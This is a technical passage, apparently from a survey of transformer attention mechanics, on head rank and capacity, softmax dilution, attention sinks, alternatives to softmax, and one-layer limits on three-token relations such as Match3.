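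Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) analysed such sparse patterns in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*. If each row and column of the pattern has at most $k$ nonzero weights, a width proportional to $k^2 \log L$ is enough for a text of $L$ tokens. Like the signatures, the proof relies on random projections, which reduce the number of dimensions while roughly preserving dot products. But the constants are large. If each of 1,024 tokens attends to one other token, and each wrong token must get less than 1% of the right one's weight, the formula gives a width of about 12,500. The theorem only covers widths up to 2,048 for a text of that length, so it guarantees nothing in this case. The signature example shows that far fewer dimensions can be enough.

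The two results also differ in where the relation is stored. Likhosherstov and colleagues use the same head weights for every pattern and choose the input vectors to suit each one, so earlier layers would have to write the relation into the residual stream. In Adler's task, the input vectors stay the same and the head's weights store the relation.

### Interference between relations in the same head

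The signature example gave every item its own coordinate. A model with 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of width 768 can't do that, so the items' vectors overlap. If the vectors are random and have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is typically about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$ in size instead of 0, so the head can identify an item only approximately. The query of "France" contains the signature of "Paris" at full strength, plus a little of the signature of every other target the head stores. The keys contain the same kind of mixture.

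Suppose a head stores $B$ relations. The dot product of a mixed query and a mixed key then contains about $B^2$ unwanted products of one stray signature with another. Each is about $\sqrt{d_k}/d_{\text{model}}$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Such terms partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of

$$\frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\sqrt{d_k}.$$

Suppose there are 4,096 items, a residual stream of width 512 and a total of 512 key dimensions. A single head of width 512 has to store all 4,096 relations. A true match scores 512, and this kind of interference has a typical size of 181. If the same 512 dimensions are split among eight heads of width 64, each head stores 512 relations. A true match then scores only 64, but the interference is about 8, so the ratio of signal to interference rises from 2.8 to 8.

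In this design, a single head needs a width proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. Splitting the relations among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads brings the total down to

$$D_K \;\propto\; \frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log m,$$

which matches the lower bound for permutation graphs up to a constant. Adler notes that this comparison doesn't rule out a better design for a single head. The lower bound itself is the same for one head and for many.

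The advantage also depends on keeping the heads' scores separate. If the layer simply added the scores of all its heads, the sum would equal the score of one wide head, with the same interference. Adler's basic version avoids this by taking the highest score over all heads. Several heads still outperform one in this design when each head has its own softmax, as in real transformers. The budget that Adler proves sufficient is then larger by a factor of $\log m$, and whether this factor is necessary remains open.

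### Experiments with stored relations

Adler trained such layers on random permutations of 64 to 512 items, with residual streams of width 16 to 64 and contexts of 16 items. For each combination, the result of interest was the smallest budget at which some number of heads reached an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 penalizes both missed edges and false ones.)

As the budget grew, performance stayed poor and then jumped to almost perfect within a narrow range. The budget at which this happened was close to

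$$D_K \approx 1.19\,\frac{m \log m}{d_{\text{model}}},$$

which accounts for 94% of the variance. The best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d_{\text{model}}$. These heads were narrow, with a median width of 11. A single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any width tested. In another experiment, each of 128 items had up to 16 neighbors instead of one. The required budget then grew with the number of edges even though the number of items stayed the same.

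In a more realistic test, Adler used a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token embeddings, which stayed fixed during training. Each of 6,144 common tokens had a randomly assigned successor, which the layer had to store in its weights. Each prompt contained 16 pairs of tokens, with each pair's embeddings added into one vector, followed by a query token. The layer had to recall the query's successor, find the pair that contained it and name the other token in that pair. All the information it needed from the prompt was at one position.

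With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly with the budget and was nearly perfect at around 512 key dimensions. Four or eight heads generally worked best. With eight heads of width 64, each head stores 768 relations, which is probably the most concrete figure available for how many one head can hold. The formula from the idealized layers gives a threshold near 100 dimensions. Several things make this task harder than the idealized one, including the softmax, the need to recognize a token inside a sum of two, and embeddings that overlap more than random vectors do.

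The single-head models did much worse. At budgets of 256 and above, many training runs ended with an accuracy near 0, and the rest stalled around 0.81. A lack of capacity can't explain the runs that collapsed, because a head of width 256 can do everything a head of width 128 can, and training at width 128 did not collapse in this way. So part of the advantage of several heads in this experiment is that they are easier to train.

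### Matching in any direction

Adler's task has a list of relations that the weights can memorize. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a task with no such list. A head receives a query vector $y$ and several candidate vectors, all of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and has to return the candidate closest to $y$. The vectors can point in any direction and are new each time.

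A single head can solve this for any number of candidates if it is as wide as the input. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y,$$

so the closest candidate is the one with the largest dot product. Setting $W_{QK}$ to a large multiple of the identity matrix makes the match score proportional to that dot product, and softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the closest candidate.

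The identity matrix has full rank, so narrow heads can't implement this solution. Amsel and colleagues proved that a single layer of narrow heads has no other efficient solution, even with only two candidates at right angles to each other. Their proof covers any formula for a head's weights that depends on the candidates only through $r$ directions. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared distance between the layer's output and the right candidate. The number of heads needed depends on how small this error has to be.

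If $\epsilon$ must be below about $1/d$, the layer needs more than

$$C \cdot 2^{\,d - (r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

heads of rank $r$, where $C$ is a constant. For $d = 512$ and $r = 64$, the exponent is 252. For $r = 128$ it is still 125. At $r = 256$ it drops to −2, so this bound has no force for heads half as wide as the input.

The second regime allows a larger error, at least $c'/(d - 2e^2 r)$. Let $p = C'/\epsilon$. The layer then needs more than

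$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{2e\,(r + p)}\right)^{p}$$

heads, with constants $c'$ and $C'$. For a given error, this grows as a power of $d/r$ when $d$ is large, and the power increases as the allowed error shrinks. So a rough answer costs a polynomial number of narrow heads, and a precise one costs an exponential number.

Amsel and colleagues also studied a variant that adds a constant to each candidate's distance. In this variant, even heads with 99% of the full width fail when $d$ is large enough, unless the number of heads or the size of their output weights is exponential in $d - r$.

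The task is hard because the two candidates are almost equally close to the query. In 512 dimensions, two random candidates are both almost at right angles to it. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the closer candidate leads by only about 0.05, and that lead is the sum of small contributions from all 512 dimensions. A head whose scores depend on only 256 dimensions picks the closer candidate about 75% of the time. With 64 dimensions, it is right about 62% of the time. Adding the outputs of many such heads gives a blend of the two candidates instead of the closer one.

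Amsel and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to return the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. They didn't use the closest point because each point would have matched itself. One-layer models learned the task accurately only with heads of width 64. A layer with 128 heads of width 32 failed, although it had 64 times as many attention parameters as a single head of width 64. In the successful one-layer models, $W_{QK}$ was almost exactly a large negative multiple of the identity, the solution from the proof with the sign reversed.

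### What depth adds

A second layer can combine the outputs of many unreliable heads into a reliable answer. Amsel and colleagues constructed a two-layer model with rank-1 heads that each pick the closer of two candidates slightly more than half the time. Every candidate carries a label in a few extra dimensions, so the sum of the heads' outputs also records how often each candidate was picked. The second layer identifies the more frequent label and retrieves the corresponding candidate's full vector. This takes on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads, which is a large number but no longer exponential.

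The construction works only for two candidates. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of a given size with heads narrower than the input can solve the task for every number of candidates. Their experiments fit this conjecture, since two-layer models with narrow heads became less accurate as the number of points increased, while those with full-width heads stayed accurate. Putting labels in separate dimensions greatly improved three-layer models with narrow heads, but adding position vectors to the points, as many transformers do, didn't help.

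In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), Kuang, Amsel and colleagues found a similar limit in deeper models. They gave six-layer transformers a series of random vectors $x$, each followed by its dot product with a hidden vector $w$, and asked for the dot product of $w$ with a new $x$. The models failed unless their heads were nearly as wide as the vectors. Kuang and colleagues then replaced $W_{QK}$ with structured matrices that have high or full rank but relatively few parameters, and these did better than standard attention for the same amount of computation. A variant also improved language models, but it was designed to spend more computation on nearby tokens, so that gain isn't evidence that language needs matches of higher rank.

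### Many narrow heads or a few wide ones

Adler's results favor many narrow heads, while those of Amsel and colleagues favor a few wide ones, because their tasks have almost opposite requirements. In Adler's task, a head of width 128 can hold a random permutation of 1,000 items when each item has its own coordinate. The permutation takes about 8,500 bits to write down, but the head only has to tell 1,000 known items apart. In the task Amsel and colleagues study, the head has to return the closest vector. That rule can be written in one line, but the head needs every dimension to follow it, because the difference between two candidates can lie in any direction.

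The gap between the best score and the rest also matters. In the signature example, a true match scores far above everything else, so the head can lose some information about each item and still find the match. In the nearest-neighbor task, the candidates are almost tied, and the dimensions a narrow head leaves out often determine which one is nearest.

Giving each head its own softmax hurts on the nearest-neighbor task but helps with stored relations. Eight heads of width 64 could together cover all 512 dimensions, and if the layer added their scores before softmax, they would solve the nearest-neighbor task as well as one full-width head. But each head applies softmax to its own scores, so it selects a candidate using only its own dimensions. With stored relations, this separation keeps interference in one head from affecting the others.

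Much of what heads do with text is closer to Adler's task. For example, a head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token only has to distinguish tokens in a finite vocabulary. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that text is discrete, but their proofs depend on vectors spread evenly in all directions. Their task is a better model of semantic search, which may have to compare a query with passages on any subject.

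Measurements of trained models suggest that heads don't use their full width. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the queries and keys that Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B produce on Wikipedia text. On average, a few directions in each head account for most of the variation in these queries and keys. This is consistent with heads making mostly coarse distinctions, but the weaker directions may still matter for rare matches. Trained models also often spread a feature over several heads, so the width of one head doesn't necessarily limit what a layer can match.

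But extra width can't always replace extra heads. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer that reads $n$ bits, one per position, and answers a yes-or-no question about them at a final query token. To determine whether the number of ones is odd, the layer needs exactly $n$ heads, however wide they are. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the result, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

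Each head computes a weighted average, and because the query token is always the same, its contribution is one linear function of the bits divided by another. Multiplying out the denominators of $H$ heads gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$. The parity of the bits flips $n$ times as the number of ones goes from 0 to $n$, and a polynomial needs a degree of at least $n$ to change sign that often, so at least $n$ heads are needed. Even telling whether exactly one of two bits is 1 takes two heads, however wide each head is.

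## How softmax turns scores into a competition

A match score depends on two tokens. The attention weight that softmax computes from it depends on every token the head can attend to, because each weight is a share of a fixed total. These shares depend only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_{r} e^{s_{ir}}} = \alpha_{ij}.$$

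Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give weights of 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. Scores of 1, −3 and −3 give the same weights, as would −10, −14 and −14, where every key is a poor match. The weights therefore show which token matches best, but not whether any token matches well. If a head looks for a verb's subject in a text that has no subject, its weights must still add up to 1. *Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) contrasts this with "absolute" relevance, which would lie on a fixed scale, would not depend on competing keys and could be zero for every key.

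The ratio of two weights depends only on the two scores involved:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}.$$

A third token can take weight away from two others, but it can't change which of the two gets more. For a head to give more weight to "road" than to "chicken" only when "wide" is also in the text, an earlier layer has to write information about "wide" into one of the vectors the head compares.

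### Sums of evidence become products

Contributions that add in the score multiply in the weight, because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so a token with two matching features can take most of the attention from tokens with only one. A single strong mismatch can also cancel several matches. If a head adds 4 for names and subtracts 10 for names that the sentence has already used, a repeated name scores −6 and gets about 1/400 of the weight of a word that scores 0. The head can therefore come close to expressing "a name that the sentence has not already used".

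Softmax weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the head always computes a weighted average. If two tokens have values of 5 and 6 along some direction, the average can be anything between 5 and 6, but it can't be their difference, 1. Subtracting one from the other takes a second head whose output matrix has the opposite sign.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero unless the causal mask removes it. Each irrelevant token therefore gets a little weight, and in a long text these small amounts add up.

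### Dilution by weak rivals

Suppose one token's score is higher than those of $n$ rivals by the same lead $\Delta$. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

| Number of rivals | Weight with a lead of 6 | Weight with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

If $n$ other tokens all have the same score, the best match must score $\ln n$ higher than they do to get half the attention weight. That difference is about 6.9 for a thousand other tokens and 13.8 for a million.

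Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no trained transformer with ordinary softmax attention over the whole text can keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens for texts of every length. If the highest and lowest scores in a text of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so all weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The spread $\delta$ has a limit that does not depend on $n$. A finite vocabulary keeps the embeddings within a bounded region, and later layers cannot push vectors arbitrarily far out because feedforward networks are continuous and attention only averages.

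The larger the spread $\delta$, the longer a text must be before the limit matters. Veličković and colleagues ran a file of about 4,000 tokens of code through two versions of Google's Gemma. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the spread averaged 5.7 and reached at most 14.8. In a text of that length, a head with the average spread can't give any token more than about 7% of its attention. A head with the largest spread could still give half its attention to one token among 2.6 million. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest spread was 32.7, and for a head with that spread the limit would matter only in texts far longer than any real one. The theorem holds for every head, but in practice it constrains typical heads much more than those with the largest spreads.

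In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to find the document that answers a question. The model chose the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents in the context, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In a layer just before the model chooses an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The whole output shrank by only about 36%, so later layers received a vector of similar size that came almost entirely from wrong documents.

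Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, but their data also show wrong documents outscoring the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the top score for 33% of questions, while the model answered only 18.8% correctly, a gap that dilution can explain. With 10,000 documents, the 33% fell to 8%, so for most questions some wrong document outscored the right one in every head in that layer. With more documents, it is more likely that a wrong one scores high by accident, as with the random signatures in Adler's construction.

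One remedy is to multiply all scores by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a learned constant. The right document's weight then becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}},$$

which no longer shrinks as $N$ grows, provided that $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. This raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. Letting only the 256 highest-scoring documents compete in the later layers raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over a fixed number of top scores doesn't disperse, since the number of competitors stays the same however long the text is. Both remedies depend on the right token already having a high score. Veličković and colleagues note that making a trained head attend only to its top-scoring token can lower accuracy, because that token is sometimes the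 wrong one.

### Are the patterns in a head independent?

Competition also makes a head's weights harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer transformers without feedforward networks in terms of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and a next token that the pair makes more or less likely. Some readers concluded that such a model is just a list of skip-trigrams, each adding its own amount to the prediction.

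The objection is that earlier tokens compete for attention, so the effect of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a model only ever sees the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and at Q it has to predict T or F. No single earlier token helps, since T follows each of them half the time. Independent skip-trigrams can't solve the task because if A, B, C and D each contribute a fixed amount, AC and BD together have the same total as AD and BC. A match score can't pick out keys with exactly one of two features for the same reason.

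Two attention heads can solve it. In the first head, B scores 10, C and D score 5, and A and Q score 0. If the string starts with B, B takes over 99% of the attention, and its value adds nothing to the prediction. If the string starts with A, the attention goes to C or D, and the head promotes T for C and F for D. The second head does the reverse, with A drawing attention away from C and D. The score between Q and C is the same in every string, but C affects the first head's output only when B is absent.

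In the same way, Python keywords in a language model's input could switch off a head that links nouns in news articles. Someone who found the noun pairs in the head's weights but didn't know that Python keywords outscore them would expect the head to be active in code too. The critics concluded that researchers can't understand such weights without knowing which tokens occur together in real text.

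Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, agreed that the example was correct and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. Olah explained that the paper had used "independent" to mean that heads work independently of each other, not that the patterns within a head do. Olah compared the scores to the binding affinities of proteins. One protein can block another by binding more strongly, but affinities are still useful to measure, because a researcher who knows them and knows which proteins are present can work out which will block which. Olah was more worried about explanations that hold only for a narrow set of texts, because they may fail on unusual inputs, where safety matters most.

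The two sides agree on the mathematics. The weights contain all the scores, and anyone who knows the tokens in a text can compute the attention pattern from those scores. But a single score isn't enough to tell how much a token will contribute. In informal tests, researchers found that skip-trigrams and simple word pairs described a trained one-layer model only moderately well.

### How a head adds nothing

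Token B in the example absorbs attention and contributes nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and many real heads need one. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. They also cite evidence that models depend on sinks. Discarding the first few tokens to save memory raises perplexity by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of them prevents this.

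*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads that earlier researchers found. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. To find out whether softmax makes such behavior necessary, Ran-Milo defined a task in which each sequence begins with a marker that carries no content. Every later token carries random content, and one of them is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the content so far, including the trigger's own. At every other token, it must output zero.

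Ran-Milo proved that every one-layer softmax model that solves this task accurately has a sink. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that any such model with worst-case error at most $\eta$ will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, put at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the marker at every position after the marker except the trigger.

The proof relies on a token's value being the same whichever position attends to it. If an ordinary token gets noticeable attention at a position where the output must be zero, its value must be close to zero. Several tokens can't reliably cancel each other out, because their content is random and the output must also be zero early in the sequence, where there are few tokens. But at the trigger the same token has to contribute its content to the average, which it can't do if its value is close to zero. The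 marker has no content to contribute, so it is the only token that can safely receive the attention at positions where the output must be zero.

The result for deeper models is weaker. It shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position other than the trigger, and it covers stacks of single-head attention layers without feedforward networks. In experiments with residual connections and several heads per layer, sinks appeared in most heads but not all. For example, one head of a four-layer model put almost no attention on the marker.

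ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task exactly with no attention on the marker. The trained ReLU models had no sinks. The one-layer theorem also extends from softmax to any mechanism whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight.

### The value of a sink

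Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out what the sink itself must look like. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on a sink with value $v_s$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens can contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

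If a head puts all its attention on the sink and outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector must be zero. If it puts 95% of its attention on the sink and the output only has to be close to zero, the sink's value vector can be slightly longer. For example, if value vectors have length at most 5 and the output has length at most 0.1, the sink's value vector can have length at most 0.37.

The head must also attend to the sink only when it should output nothing. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero if a token pointed in a certain direction and to reproduce the token otherwise. The trained head had a sink with a value close to zero, and one direction dominated $W_{QK}$. This kind of switch needs only a single product of two measurements. One measures how strongly the query has the feature that calls for no output, and the other picks out the sink's key. When the feature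 is strong, the sink's score rises above all the others. Very large entries in the sink's vector can have the same effect without a dominant direction in the weights, so neither sign alone proves that a head is switching itself off.

In image models, Fesser and colleagues found a second kind of sink, whose values have ordinary length. These "broadcast" sinks add nearly the same vector to every position. The two kinds look the same in an attention map but respond differently to interventions. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed the model's final representations very little, whereas removing the attention to it changed them a lot. For a broadcast sink, both interventions had a large effect. Replacing its value with one from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what it adds seems to be the same for every image.

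### Disagreements about why sinks exist

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) presents the no-op account as the simplest explanation. It reports that the account's main prediction, small values at sinks, holds in BERT, LLaMA, OLMo and image transformers, but that the account doesn't yet explain how high scores and small values come to reinforce each other during training.

Other researchers think that sinks carry information. Rizwan and colleagues describe one view of the sink as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which sinks encode global information that affects the output. In language models, the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to anything after it, so a fixed marker at the start has the same value in every text. It can contribute a useful constant, but no information about the text.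 This limit doesn't apply to sinks at later positions or in image models without a causal mask.

The sources also disagree about the cause, though their results are compatible. Ran-Milo concludes that normalization drives sinks, not the task or the training process. Rizwan and colleagues attribute them to the training objective rather than the architecture, because changing only the objective removed almost all of the sink from one of their models. A softmax head needs a sink if its task requires it to contribute nothing at some positions and pass on content at others, and a different objective may not require this. The models of Rizwan and colleagues had only about a million parameters, so they don't show what happens in large ones. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several influences that earlier studies found, including the optimizer, the data, the loss and the normalization.

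### Alternatives to softmax

Sinks tend to come with extremely large entries in the residual stream, which make it harder to run a model with low-precision numbers. Several alternatives to sinks also let heads add nothing to the residual stream.

The smallest change is to add a learned constant to the softmax denominator, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models do. It acts like an extra token with no value, so a head's weights can sum to much less than one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which this constant absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the constant out. The constant also does little about dilution. In the retrieval model of Gollapudi and colleagues, it raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only from 0.2% to 2.5%, because it takes weight from all tokens and can't give any back to the right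 one.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. In the 15-billion-parameter model, it cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and raised the score on a long-context test at 128,000 tokens from 31.7 to 58.8. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the drop in first-token attention in their tiny models. In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating removed the no-op sinks but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

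Entmax weights still sum to one, but low ones are set to exactly zero. In one version, each weight is the score minus a threshold, or zero if the score is below the threshold. Scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 give a threshold of 1.4 and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and adding any number of tokens with scores below 1.4 would not change these weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) trained an entmax model on sequences of 64 tokens, and it still recalled 95.3% of associations at 65,000 tokens. An entmax head may ignore too many tokens when many are relevant, so the paper made the sharpness adjustable. Entmax doesn't remove the need for a sink, because it meets both conditions of Ran-Milo's theorem: its weights sum to one, and an extra token never raises another token's weight.

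Softpick, a rectified version of softmax, lets every weight be zero:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_r \lvert e^{s_{ir}} - 1 \rvert}.$$

In softpick, a token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator. A match with a score of 5 would get a weight of only 0.19 among 1,000 tokens that score −1. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) shows why dropping these tokens from the denominator doesn't work. At the start of training, every layer has some positions where all scores are negative, and positions where nearly all are negative produce enormous gradients, so the model learns nothing. Softpick trains stably, but where all scores are negative, the head gets no signal that could reactivate it. In a 230-million-parameter model, 29 of 238 heads ended up inactive. That model also failed to retrieve any hidden number from texts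 of about 1,000 tokens, although a smaller one retrieved 99.8%. Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so the difference could be due to chance.

ReLU attention has a different drawback. Without normalization, it computes sums instead of averages, so repeating a text would double the output. Ran-Milo's version divides by the number of positions to correct this, so each weight shrinks as the text grows.

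Differential attention computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other, so a head can give a token negative weight and remove what the two patterns share. *SEMA* (2025) shows that differential attention still disperses in long texts. Both patterns flatten as tokens are added, and so does their difference.

Nakanishi's own proposal, called screening, drops the competition altogether. It scales queries and keys to length 1, so that their dot product $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and computes each token's relevance separately:

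$$\left[\max\left(1 - \frac{1-s}{r},\, 0\right)\right]^2.$$

The head learns $r$, which sets how close a match must be to count. With $r = 0.5$, a token with $s = 0.9$ gets 0.64 and any token with $s \le 0.5$ gets 0, whatever else the text contains. Nakanishi compared 12 attention mechanisms in otherwise identical 353-million-parameter models. Screening was the only one that both predicted text well and, without any adjustment for length, retrieved reliably beyond the 4,096 tokens used in training. Nakanishi trained only one model per mechanism. Screening also includes a learned limit on how far back each head can attend, and retrieval was much worse without it, so removing competition can't explain the whole gain.

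## Relations among three or more tokens

A head can relate one token to many others if it can score each match separately. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a task in which each token in a text of $N$ tokens specifies $q$ positions, and the model must average the contents of those positions. A single head can do this if its width is proportional to $q \log N$, but much narrower heads can't. Relations that involve three tokens jointly are harder, because a match score depends on only two tokens.

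### Match2: finding a partner

Sanford and colleagues compare two tasks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to $M-1$. Every position can attend to the whole list. In Match2, the model has to output 1 at each number that can be added to a number in the list to give a multiple of $M$. With $M = 10$, it has to output 1 at a 3 if the list contains a 7.

A head of width 3 can solve this by placing the numbers on a circle:

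$$q(x) = c\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{10},\ 1\right), \qquad k(y) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{10},\ -\sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{10},\ 0\right).$$

Their dot product is $c \cos(2\pi(x+y)/10)$, which reaches its maximum, $c$, exactly when $x + y$ is a multiple of 10. The third entry is for a blank token at the end of the list, whose key, (0, 0, 1), always scores $c$, the same as a perfect match. The blank token has a value of 0, and every number has a value of 1. When there is no partner, the blank token takes nearly all the attention, like an attention sink.

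For the query 3 in the list 3, 7, 6, 2, the weights depend heavily on $c$.

| Token | Score divided by $c$ | Weight with $c = 1$ | Weight with $c = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (itself) | −0.81 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.499 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.04 | 0.000 |
| blank | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.499 |

The head's output is the total weight on the numbers. When $c = 1$, this is 0.68, and it falls only to 0.53 if we remove the 7 from the list, because 6 is almost as good a match. When $c = 30$, it is 0.50 with the 7 and 0.003 without it, and a feedforward network can easily turn these into 1 and 0.

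A width of 3 is enough for any $M$. But before scaling, a perfect match scores only about $20/M^2$ higher than the next-best number, so $c$ has to grow roughly as $M^2 \log N$. The 1,000 keys spaced around a circle in the discussion of rank also needed few dimensions but very large scores.

### Match3: the limit for one layer

In Match3, the model has to output 1 at each number that belongs to a triple whose sum is a multiple of $M$. With $M = 10$, 3 belongs to such a triple if the list also contains 1 and 6. The 3 and the 1 need the 6 to form this triple, but the attention score between them is the same whether or not the list contains a 6. A single layer can still collect information about the whole list and leave the search for triples to the feedforward network, but it can collect only a limited amount.

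Suppose a layer has $H$ heads whose queries, keys and outputs have length $d$, with $p$ bits per number. Sanford and colleagues proved that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for large enough $N$ and any $M \ge N+1$, no such layer solves Match3 on every list of $N$ numbers if

$$d\,p\,H \le \frac{c\,N}{\log\log N}.$$

The feedforward networks before and after the heads may compute any function. The theorem covers only one layer, and it doesn't rule out a layer that is right on most lists. It also implies little about lists of ordinary length. The proof gives no value for $c$. If $c$ were 1, a layer with GPT-3's 96 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers would be too small only for lists of roughly half a million numbers or more.

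The proof turns the layer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice and Bob each hold a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and they want to know whether there is a place where both have a 1. In the worst case, any deterministic procedure for this takes at least $n$ bits of communication. Sanford and colleagues encode the two lists as one Match3 input. With $n = 3$ and $M = 10$, the input starts with a 0, followed by three numbers from Alice and three from Bob. Both write a 1 wherever their list has a zero. Where it has a one, Alice writes 2, 3 or 4, depending on the place, and Bob writes 8, 7 or 6. If Alice holds 0, 1, 1 and Bob holds 1, 1, 0, the input is

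$$0,\quad 1, 3, 4,\quad 8, 7, 1.$$

The initial 0 belongs to a triple, $0 + 3 + 7 = 10$, because both lists have a one in second place. No other combination of their numbers can complete a triple with the 0. (The three numbers have to be different tokens, since otherwise the 0 would always form a triple with itself.)

Suppose that one layer solves Match3. Each head's output at the 0 is a weighted average, which is a ratio of two sums over the list. Alice can compute her half of both sums from her own numbers, and Bob can compute his. Bob can then finish the calculation if Alice sends him a few numbers per head, about $d\,p\,H \log\log N$ bits in total. If that were less than $n$, which is about $N/2$, they would need less communication than the known minimum.

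This argument fails if a number can have unlimited precision, because Alice could then pack her whole list into one number. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with unlimited precision, the layer's size must grow at least as some power of $N$ to solve Match3. The paper defines size as the largest of the number of heads, the width, and the number of parameters in the feedforward network after the heads.

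Their proof treats half of the list as the settings of a classifier and the other half as its input. For Match3, the settings can sort some set of about $N/2$ inputs into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. In a small layer, the settings affect the output only through a few numbers and a small network, which can't produce that many classifications. The proof therefore has to limit the feedforward network, which Sanford and colleagues left unrestricted.

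### What remains a conjecture for deeper models

Neither theorem covers models with more than one layer. Two layers with one narrow head each can solve the task on the lists used in the proof with Alice and Bob. The first layer uses Match2 to check each of Alice's numbers for a partner, and the second checks whether any of them has one.

Sanford and colleagues conjectured that, for unrestricted lists, a model with $D$ layers would still need $d\,p\,H\,D$ to grow as a power of $N$. Their argument is heuristic. In a long list of random numbers with one hidden triple, any two numbers from the triple look unrelated, so the model can only bring them together by chance. They assume that each position can gather information about at most $d\,p\,H\,D$ numbers. Under this assumption, a model would usually miss the triple if the product were well below $\sqrt{N}$. However, one head per layer is enough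 if width times depth reaches the order of $N^2$, because the layers can then check every pair in turn.

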